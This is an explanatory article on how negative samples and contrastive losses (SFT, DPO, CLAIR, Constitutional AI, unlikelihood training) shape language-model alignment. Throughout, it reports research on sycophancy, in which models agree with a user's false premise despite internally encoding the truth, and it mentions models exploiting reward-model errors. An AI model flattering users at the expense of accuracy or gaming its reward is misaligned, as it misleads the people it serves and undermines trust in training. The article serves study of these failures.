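# Negative samples and contrastive objectives in language-model alignment

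## What a model learns from good and bad answers

Alignment training is the stage of development in which a language model's makers try to make it behave according to intended values. They may want it to refuse to help with a poisoning, or to tell a user the truth when a falsehood would please more. Much of this training uses example answers. Some methods give the model only good answers to imitate. Others add bad answers, called negative samples, and make those less likely, often while making a corrected version more likely. A contrastive objective is a loss that depends on how the model scores a good answer relative to a bad one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts training on such comparisons among the minimum requirements for a good model since late 2023.

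A user might say they are about to visit Australia's capital, Sydney, and ask what to see there. One answer congratulates them on choosing the capital and lists the sights. Another politely mentions that the capital is Canberra, then lists the same sights. The first answer is the negative, written y−, and the second is the corrected target, y+. Researchers call the fault in y− sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

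A model often gives a bad answer even though it has the information to recognize the mistake. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses the same mistake about Sydney to introduce a study of twelve open-weight models. In each model, a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carried a signal separating true statements from false ones, both when the model assessed an isolated claim and when a user had asserted the claim. Silencing those heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%. So training against y− usually has to change how the network uses information it already contains.

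### Tokens, answers and gradient steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the answer so far, the network computes a score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose a model is completing the text "The capital of Australia is" and has a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores of 2.0 for Canberra, 1.8 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 51%, 42% and 7%. Because the probabilities must sum to one, one token's probability can rise only if another's falls.

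An answer y is a run of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 30%, the answer's log-probability is about −120, which is ordinary for a good answer. Changes in log-probability are more informative, since a rise of 0.7 doubles the answer's probability wherever it started.

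Training changes these numbers by gradient descent. A loss function scores the model's current output with a single number, where lower is better. The training program calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Each such update is called a gradient step.

### Imitating good answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this to answers the developers approve of. It minimises the negative log-probability of y+:

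L_SFT = −Σ_t log π(y+_t | x, y+_<t)

Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but only on the tokens of the answer, so that the model does not learn to predict the user's questions. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at each position as a distribution that puts probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other token.

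The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is the current probabilities minus the target. With Canberra as the target, a step of size 1 on the three scores above adds 0.49 to Canberra's score and subtracts 0.42 from Sydney's and 0.07 from Melbourne's. The new probabilities are 71%, 23% and 6%. Sydney's score falls the most only because Sydney was likely to begin with. The loss doesn't distinguish dangerous alternatives from harmless ones, so a harmless rewording of the correction with the same 42% probability would have had its score lowered just as much.

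In a real network, answers share parameters, so a training step on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human-labelled dialogues. The log-probabilities of the rejected answers rose along with those of the preferred answers, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

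Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, followed the same process in more detail. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers and, every 25 updates, measured the log-probability of various other answers to 500 of the same prompts. The log-probabilities of rejected answers and of rewordings of the preferred answer rose slightly at first and then fell. Those of random shuffles of the preferred answer's words fell from the start. Ren and Sutherland explain that raising the probability of the preferred answer, y+, also raises the probability of answers the network represents as similar to it. But because probabilities must sum to one, raising y+ also pushes down the probability of every answer other than y+. The first effect weakens as the model fits y+, and the second then dominates.

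Hong and colleagues may have stopped before the fall began, though they also used a different model. Either way, the flattering answer and the correction in the Sydney example share a topic, a tone and most of their words, so early training on the correction should make both more likely. Ren and Sutherland found a related side effect in which SFT kept raising the probability of a good answer to one training question as a reply to a different one, which they offer as an explanation for some hallucinations.

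### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The preferred answer can be a revision of the rejected one, but in many datasets the two are independent attempts at the same prompt, and someone has picked the better one.

People came to give feedback as comparisons because nobody can write down human values as a loss function and because, Lambert adds, both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents from people's choices between short stretches of Atari play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts.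 Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred.

The comparisons train a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single score r(x, y) in place of token probabilities. The score has to predict the labellers' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y+ beats y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

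The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the correction about Canberra scores 2 points above the flattery, the formula predicts that 88% of judges would choose it. Adding 10 points to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model being trained samples answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a model trained too far towards its scores will exploit its errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that common algorithms also lower the probability of sampled answers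 that score worse than expected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

A preference pair shows which of two answers is better, but not whether the better one is good. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, imagine a dataset in which preferred answers deserve about 8 out of 10 and rejected ones about 6. A model whose own answers already deserve 9 could get worse by learning to produce the preferred ones.

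The label can also favour the wrong answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described each pair of answers in Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data by 23 features. It found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour. The labels in a recent dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, seem to favour the wrong answer less often. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true premises. According to the same paper, contrastive training can still pass on sycophancy through data with no visible bias towards it.

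Comparisons may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. On every test, the SFT-only version scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the version that also had preference training. SFT had lowered the score on one test and raised it on the other two. The SFT data was general-purpose, however, so the result does not show how SFT on targeted corrections would affect sycophancy.

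### Two outcomes and their tests

Training on negative samples could improve a model's conduct but make it worse at other tasks. Researchers therefore measure both value adherence (how often the model behaves as its intended values require) and general capability (its performance on tasks the alignment data did not target).

To test refusals, testers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, such as requests for working malware, and measure the share it declines. A model that declines everything gets a perfect score, so careful testers also count false refusals by sending harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

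Honesty tests vary more. The three that Yang and colleagues ran all concern sycophancy:

- SycEval puts mathematical and medical questions to the model and then disputes its answers, first with a bare objection and finally with a citation. The figure of interest is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- A test by Perez and colleagues opens with a user's biography and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. It counts how often the choice matches the user's view. There is frequently no correct answer, so it measures agreement more than dishonesty.
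- ELEPHANT draws on requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where readers had already ruled that the writer was in the wrong. A judge model checks whether the answer validates the writer emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

Measuring how well an answer matches the developer's written description of the intended character also depends on a judge, usually another language model. The judge's ratings are rough. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), a judge marked some answers down to 85 or 90 although a manual reading found no misalignment in them, so a gap of a few points between two training methods may not reflect a real difference.

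Four capability tests recur in this literature. GSM8K contains multi-step grade-school maths word problems and is scored on the final number. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, including law and medicine; a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as Lambert's example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. In AlpacaEval, a judge model chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference model's answer to the same prompt, and the score is the tested model's share of wins. Hong and colleagues used both versions of the test, the first with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference and the second with GPT-4. Judges tend to favour long answers, so some studies, including that of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, report a win rate that corrects for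 length.

Today's strongest models solve nearly all of GSM8K. Alignment researchers mostly use it to check whether training has harmed a model, since a lower score afterwards suggests that it has. Scores also depend on the set-up. For example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem, five before each MMLU-Pro question and none for IFEval. Before-and-after scores from a single study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

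A researcher can train one copy of a model on corrections and another on the same corrections plus the negatives, then use these measures to compare the two. Wang and colleagues write the combined loss as a sum of a positive part, which raises y+, and a negative part, which lowers y−. They report that researchers disagree about what the negative part does. Some describe it as targeted forgetting, others as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting its data too closely. A third group thinks that making one answer less likely steers the model towards particular others.

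The practical evidence also seems unsettled at first. *Emergent Alignment* reports that attempts to steer a model with SFT alone failed, and it calls the negatives critical, but more or better corrections might have worked. Training on a correction that names Canberra already lowers Sydney's probability through the softmax. What does the negative add to training on the correction alone?

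## How bad answers and their corrections are produced

A model trained on a bad answer and its correction learns from the differences between them. If they differ only in whether they name Sydney as Australia's capital, the model has little else to learn from the comparison. If they also differ in length, tone and layout, training can reward any of those differences, and the developer may not notice.

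### Sampling answers and judging them

The conventional method needs a set of prompts, the model being trained, and a judge, which can be a person or another model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers from their own model after SFT. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness for most prompts. The highest-scoring answer became y+ and the lowest-scoring became y−.

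Researchers call answers on-policy when they come from the model being trained. An on-policy negative is a mistake the model makes, so the model assigns it some probability that training can remove.

But the judge can only choose among the answers it gets. If all four congratulate the user on picking the capital, the judge will pick the one with the best sightseeing advice, and neither answer in the pair will correct the false premise. To limit the effect of length on the labels, the LLM-jp-4 developers also dropped every pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

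### Revising a draft

An editor can turn a bad answer into a good one even when the model has produced no good answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its own harmful answers. The model had been trained only to be helpful, and they gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, it produced an answer advising against the hacking. They ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random to guide the critique and the rewrite.

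This loop yields a draft and a correction for every prompt, but the supervised stage of Constitutional AI did not train on the drafts, even as negative examples. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, together with ordinary helpful answers. Training first used rejected answers in the next stage, where the fine-tuned model sampled two new answers to each prompt, another model chose the one that better fitted a principle, and the choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

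The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further while the helpfulness score fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and in large models skipping them made little difference.

People can do the editing too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta's annotators were teaching Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine, they compared two candidate messages at each step. If both had major problems, the annotator edited one and the conversation continued from the edited version.

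A revised answer isn't necessarily better than the original. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a method they call refine contrast, in which a model answers a question, revises its answer after a general instruction to improve it, and the revision is labelled as the better of the two. In a sample of pairs from Yi-34B-Chat, GPT-4 preferred the revision in 55.5% of cases and PairRM, a reward model, in 50.5%. With labels this close to chance, training would often penalise the better answer. Constitutional AI probably did better because its drafts were badly harmful and its instructions named the fault.

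In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a stronger model do the editing. The model being trained writes y−, and the stronger model changes as little as possible to produce y+. They prompt the stronger model to act as a teacher correcting a student, making the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging while copying every part that needs no correction. It first reasons about what to change, and it must not mention in the new answer that it is correcting anything.

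Applied to the traveller's question about Sydney, the process might start with this draft:

- y−: "Great choice! Australia's capital has plenty to see. Start with the Opera House, then take the ferry to Manly."

The reviser receives the question and the draft. It notices that the second sentence repeats the user's mistake and that the sightseeing advice is fine, and it returns:

- y+: "Great choice! Sydney has plenty to see, though the capital is Canberra. Start with the Opera House, then take the ferry to Manly."

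Real revisions can change more than the error. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to interpret a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Its answer counted two Paris restaurants in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrected the count but added an unrequested remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The instruction to be more engaging encourages such additions.

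### Why small edits help

A contrastive objective works on the difference between two log-probabilities:

log π(y+ | x) − log π(y− | x)

Each of these is a sum over tokens. Both answers about Sydney begin with "Great choice!" after the same prompt, so the terms for those tokens are equal and cancel, contributing nothing to the gradient. Once the answers diverge, even identical words follow different text, so the terms for "Start with the Opera House" no longer cancel exactly. But the network's calculations at those words should be similar in both answers, so the upward push in one should roughly offset the downward push in the other, leaving a gradient that mostly concerns the capital.

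Suppose the preferred answer, y+, is a numbered itinerary with headings that mentions Canberra in its last line. Training pushes up the probability of almost every token in y+ and pushes down that of almost every token in the rejected answer, y−. The model can reduce its loss by learning to write headings, because nothing in the pair marks the last line as the important one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, since the label applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify which features made it better. They propose using pairs that differ in fewer ways, although nearly identical pairs can backfire by making the preferred answer less likely too.

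### Four datasets from the same prompts

To test the idea, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and made pairs in four ways. They used GPT-4-turbo to revise and judge answers, except in the off-policy dataset, which used UltraFeedback's existing answers and judgements. After discarding badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much, they had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs in each dataset. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before training.

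| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.11% | 1,108 | 49.10% |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39.06% | 1,258 | 46.10% |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers from other models | Worse of the two | 18.05% | 1,203 | 44.15% |
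| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written from scratch | Llama's answer | 24.35% | 1,607 | 43.90% |

Token overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. If we count words instead of tokens, the two answers about Sydney share 16 of 21, or 76%. Edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. CLAIR's pairs were the most alike on both measures, though two samples from the same model had nearly as much token overlap. CLAIR's average edit distance of 1,108 characters is also large for revisions meant to be minimal.

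CLAIR's first place is less secure than it looks in the table. Each score is the best from 18 checkpoints under each of five training objectives, and CLAIR's best came with APO-zero, a loss that the same paper introduced. With DPO, CLAIR reached 42.00%, while on-policy judging reached 45.45%. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, CLAIR still led, but the best gains from the four datasets were all between 4.80 and 5.95 points. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, on-policy judging gained up to 7.63 points and CLAIR up to 5.08.

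The comparison between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred is more informative because in both datasets GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers and Llama wrote the rejected ones. Under DPO, the best checkpoint trained on Stronger Preferred scored 5.00 points below the starting model, while the best one trained on CLAIR scored 0.55 above it. On the later questions, the changes were −3.10 for Stronger Preferred and +5.05 for CLAIR. APO-zero produced a similar difference between the two datasets.

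Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the score by up to 2.45 points with GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers and by up to 0.65 with the revisions. The fresh answers also did better on the later questions. The damage under DPO therefore seems to have come from comparing the fresh answers with Llama's drafts, from which they differed in many irrelevant ways, rather than from the quality of the fresh answers themselves.

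### Taking answers from other models

Pairing a stronger model's answer with the trained model's own takes little work because it needs neither a judge nor a reviser, but it can give very poor results in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, and trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them with DPO. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5, counting a 5 as a successful attack.

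When GPT-4o generated the preferred answers (y+) and the model itself generated the rejected ones (y−), 30% to 66% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When the model generated both answers and a reward model chose between them, 1% to 29% succeeded. In a similar comparison on general prompts, the methods' average scores on five general tests differed little.

The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang, Chen and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise superficial features of GPT-4o's writing and little about safety. They looked for these features in a similar dataset that used human-preferred answers as y+, where training gave a 51% attack success rate. The rate was 49% after matching the lengths of the two answers, 60%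 after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching their relevance to the prompt. The models were therefore not relying mainly on any one of these features.

Bad labels could explain some of the failure. In the direct pairings, GPT-4o's answer was always labeled as better, even if the model's own answer was already a sound refusal. Training would then have made that refusal less likely. In another version of the experiment, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by eleven models, including GPT-4o. Attacks then succeeded only 2 to 15 percentage points more often than with self-generated pairs. This change improved the labels, but it also meant that the source of an answer no longer revealed its label, so it's hard to know which mattered more.

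Writing a refusal may not require a stronger model or a person. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones that Index, a small language model, generated when given suitable instructions in the system prompt, and chose the model's own refusals as y+.

Both answers in a pair can also come from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers built Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the dataset whose labels usually went against answers that endorsed a false premise. For some pairs they took y+ from Qwen3 32B and y− from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and based the label on size alone. For others a GPT model judged answers from a pool of models. Their first attempt at the judged pairs brought no gains and even hurt performance compared with an older dataset. They suspected that most of the models in the pool were so good that the best and worst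 answers hardly differed, so they deliberately made the rejected answers worse. In the conversational data they also limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens.

A pair can have a large gap in quality and still be similar in style, so this need not contradict the advice from *More is Less*, where Wang, Chen and colleagues found that pairs that were too easy to tell apart did the harm. They also found the lowest attack rates at moderate separability, and suggest that pairs that are very hard to tell apart may have weak or contradictory labels.

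Another drawback of borrowed answers is that the model in training may never make the mistakes in y− and may already write better answers than y+. In the off-policy dataset of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers.

### Asking for a bad answer

A developer who wants answers with a particular fault can prompt a model to produce them. *RLCD* (2023) generates each pair with two prompts, one encouraging the desired quality and the other its opposite. The first prompt's output becomes y+ and the second's becomes y−, with no judge involved. The paper recommends making the prompts as similar as possible, for example by changing only "harmless" to "harmful", because any other difference could carry over into the answers. For the Sydney question, the two prompts might ask for a truthful and an untruthful reply.

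Models don't always follow such prompts. When *PopAlign* tested them, GPT-4's judgment matched the resulting label in 75.5% of pairs and PairRM's in 56.5%. Agreement rose to 91.5% and 85.5% when the model had to think about what would make an answer good or bad before writing one. For labels based on model size, which compared a 34-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, agreement was 88% and 73%.

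A correctly labelled negative sample can still be of little use in training. A model told to be untruthful might write that Australia's capital is Melbourne, an error it would rarely make without that instruction. Penalising that sentence does little to reduce the model's tendency to agree with a user who says the capital is Sydney.

*PopAlign* mixes pairs from six methods, including refine contrast and both kinds of prompting, because different methods may have different faults. After DPO on the mixture, Yi-6B-Chat scored 19.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.9% after training on RLCD's pairs and 11.8% before training. The mixture supplied six pairs for every prompt, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

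### Searching for hard negatives

A hard negative is a bad answer that the model has trouble telling from a good one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, give a mathematical reason for preferring them. The AAAI conference published the final version in March 2026. Their method, MC-PO, starts with several candidate negatives for each prompt and scores each one by how far training has raised its probability above the reference model's:

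r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

It then draws one candidate at random, with probabilities given by

w_i = exp(β r_i) / Σ_j exp(β r_j)

where β is a constant that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. If three candidates have values of βr of 1, 0 and −1, MC-PO picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The scores change as the model learns, and so does the choice of negative.

The argument for using hard negatives is based on viewing preference training as estimating how probable the preferred answer is among all possible answers. Summing over every answer the model could give is impossible, so a few negatives stand in for the rest. Answers with high scores make up most of the sum, so sampling these hard negatives gives a better estimate. With one negative, the loss is the same as DPO's. Hard negatives also produce larger updates, because the gradient shrinks when the model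 already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

The experiments used Nectar, a dataset that ranks seven answers from different models for each prompt. Chen and colleagues took the top answer as y+ and dropped the second, since it might be too good to serve as a negative, which left five candidate negatives. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons, against 33.7% for DPO with randomly chosen negatives. That 2.1-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the DPO result between runs, which was 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, another test scored by a judge model, the figures were 63.8% and 60.3%. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest score gave worse and more erratic results.

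The gains were smaller when all candidates came from one model, because those candidates were too alike. MC-PO also added about 30% to training time. These tests measure general helpfulness, so they don't show whether hard negatives improve refusals or honesty.

A hard negative need not be nearly identical to the preferred answer. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues made negatives by swapping two tokens in the preferred answer. A model trained on those pairs with DPO won about 1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. When the corrupted answer was only one of the candidates, MC-PO reached 29.0% and random selection 23.6%.

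*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing pairs by their gap in quality alone with also considering their difficulty. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to write like particular users. They sampled ten candidates per prompt and measured each one's word overlap with what the user had written. One version of their method picked the pair with the largest gap in overlap. Another multiplied that gap by a factor that favours pairs the model is unsure of or ranks wrongly. On four writing tasks, the extra factor raised ROUGE-1, an overlap score between 0 and 1, by between 0.0004 and 0.013. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the quality gap, although both versions had an advantage because they chose pairs using the kind of measure later used to grade them.

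The same study compared synthetic negatives with real ones. The task was to write book reviews in a given user's style, so y+ was that user's own review. The real negatives were other people's reviews, and the synthetic ones came from a language model. With DPO, real negatives scored higher on all three overlap measures, including ROUGE-1 (0.360 against 0.332). With the study's own selection method, synthetic negatives scored higher on ROUGE-1 (0.386 against 0.375) but lower on METEOR, which also credits looser matches (0.299 against 0.344).

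Jin and colleagues conclude that synthetic negatives can replace real ones under their method, but in their results plain DPO did better with real reviews. One possible reason is that people wrote both reviews in each real pair, so the model couldn't reduce its loss just by learning to tell human writing from machine writing. However, other people's reviews aren't bad answers in the way that a sycophantic reply is, so the result may not carry over to negatives that illustrate a fault.

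## Unlikelihood training

Supervised fine-tuning makes a wrong token less likely only because the probabilities have to sum to one. Unlikelihood training adds a direct penalty on tokens that the developer has marked as negatives. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position in the text, the loss is

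L = −log p(target) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

The first term is the SFT loss. In the second, c runs over the negative tokens for that position, and the constant α weights their penalty. A negative token with a probability of 1% adds about 0.01 to the penalty, one at 60% adds 0.92, and one at 99% adds 4.6.

### Choosing the negatives

Repetition was a serious problem for language models in 2019. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. When a passage broke off partway through a list of languages, the network wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. Across all its continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

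Token-level unlikelihood training uses human-written text. At each position, the target is the actual next word, and the negatives are all the other words that have already appeared in the passage. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the negatives for the last position are "The", "capital", "of", "Australia" and "is". This requires no labelling, but the model never trains on its own repetitive text.

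Sequence-level training uses text that the model generates itself, so its negatives are on-policy. The model continues a 50-word opening for 100 words. Wherever it repeats an earlier run of words, each word of the repeat becomes a negative at its position. The correct word for that position is unknown, so these updates use only the penalty. Welleck and colleagues mixed these penalty updates about equally with updates on human text.

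Token-level training reduced the share of duplicates from 44.2% to 28.3%, and a further 1,500 updates that included sequence-level training lowered it to 5.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's continuations to the original's in 82% of comparisons.

The method also worked on an existing model, GPT-2, where sequence-level training cut duplicates from 50.6% to 4.2%. GPT-2's perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49, less than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles, which reached 15.82. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) combined the penalty with reinforcement learning that rewarded varied text. In a small GPT-2 model, this combination reduced duplicates to as little as 0.5%, compared with 5.6% for unlikelihood training alone.

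### What the penalty does to the scores

The penalty −log(1 − p) depends on the model's scores only through p, the probability of the negative. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Under the softmax, the derivative of p with respect to the negative's own score is p(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the score of another token j is −p·p_j. Multiplying these together gives the gradient of the penalty:

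- for the negative's score: p
- for the score of any other token j: −p_j · p/(1 − p)

A gradient step of size 1 lowers the negative token's score by p and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability.

Suppose that a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 10%, Sydney 60% and all other tokens together 30%. Canberra is the target, Sydney is the negative, and α is 1. A step of size 1 changes the scores as follows:

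| Token | Probability | Change from likelihood | Change from penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (target) | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.15 | +1.05 |
| Sydney (negative) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| All others | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

Both terms raise Canberra's score and lower Sydney's, but they push the other tokens' scores in opposite directions. The likelihood term lowers each of these scores by the token's probability. The penalty subtracts 0.6 from Sydney's score and distributes it among the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which total 0.4. Each one therefore gains 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 times its probability, which is more than the likelihood term subtracts.

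The other tokens gain when α·p/(1 − p) > 1, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Below 0.5, p is smaller than the combined probability of the remaining tokens, 1 − p, so the likelihood term outweighs the penalty.

If Melbourne is the only other token, the step leaves Canberra at 35%, Sydney at 22% and Melbourne at 43%. The likelihood term alone would have left them at 31%, 41% and 28%. The penalty lowers Sydney much further, but it makes Melbourne, which is also wrong, the model's most likely answer. Further steps would lower Melbourne's score again, since Sydney is now below 50%.

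Without the likelihood term, Melbourne's score would rise three times as much as Canberra's, because Melbourne started out three times as likely. The penalty contains no information about which alternative is correct.

### Why the form of the penalty matters

A developer could also penalise a bad token by minimising log p directly. Both penalties make the token less likely, but they push hardest at opposite ends of the scale:

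| Probability of the negative | Fall in its score under −log(1 − p) | Fall in its score under log p |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The unlikelihood penalty weakens as the model assigns a lower probability, p, to the negative. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that the absolute values of the loss's gradient with respect to the logits sum to 2p. When there are several negatives, the paper's loss uses their combined probability as p.

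The unlikelihood penalty has a bounded gradient with respect to the model's logits, although some recent papers describe it as unstable. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns of exploding gradients on tokens the model is sure of, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) traces the instability to the factor p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p, the penalized token's probability, approaches 1. But this factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which add up to 1 − p, so the total gradient on their logits can't exceed p. The loss itself does become infinite at p = 1, so the training method in *Pivot-SD* (2026) keeps p slightly below 1 when calculating it.

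Minimising log p has the opposite problem. The logarithm has no lower bound. It is −4.6 at a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, so training can keep reducing the loss by making an already very unlikely answer even less likely. Each of these updates also changes parameters that good answers depend on. Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by making smaller updates as the bad answer becomes unlikely.

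Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and compared it with a baseline they called "unlikelihood", which maximised log π(y+) and minimised log π(y−), with a weight of at most 1 on the second term. The trained model's summaries of Reddit posts repeated the word "when" over and over. They left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were generally meaningless, which they attributed to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood.

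Rafailov and colleagues cited Welleck and colleagues for this baseline but replaced −log(1 − p) with the unbounded log π(y−). The baseline's failure is therefore weak evidence against the original loss, which Welleck and colleagues had used to reduce this kind of repetition.

### Penalising whole answers

In alignment, the negative is usually a whole answer. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to every token of replies that contradicted something a speaker had said earlier. They took the replies from a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used the contradictions as negatives and the other pairs as ordinary training targets.

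Before unlikelihood training, Li and colleagues' dialogue model often assigned higher probability to replies that contradicted an earlier sentence than to neutral ones. They attribute this partly to the words that contradictions share with the earlier sentence. Given one reply of each kind, the model gave the neutral one the lower perplexity in only 18% of cases before training and 78% after. On full conversations, the figure rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue increased only from 11.4 to 11.9 in the sentence-pair experiment and to 11.8 in the full-conversation one.

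The negatives may not account for all of the improvement, because the unlikelihood model also trained on the consistent pairs, while the comparison model had trained only on Reddit threads and other conversations. The tests measured which reply the model assigned a higher probability, not how often it contradicted itself in conversation.

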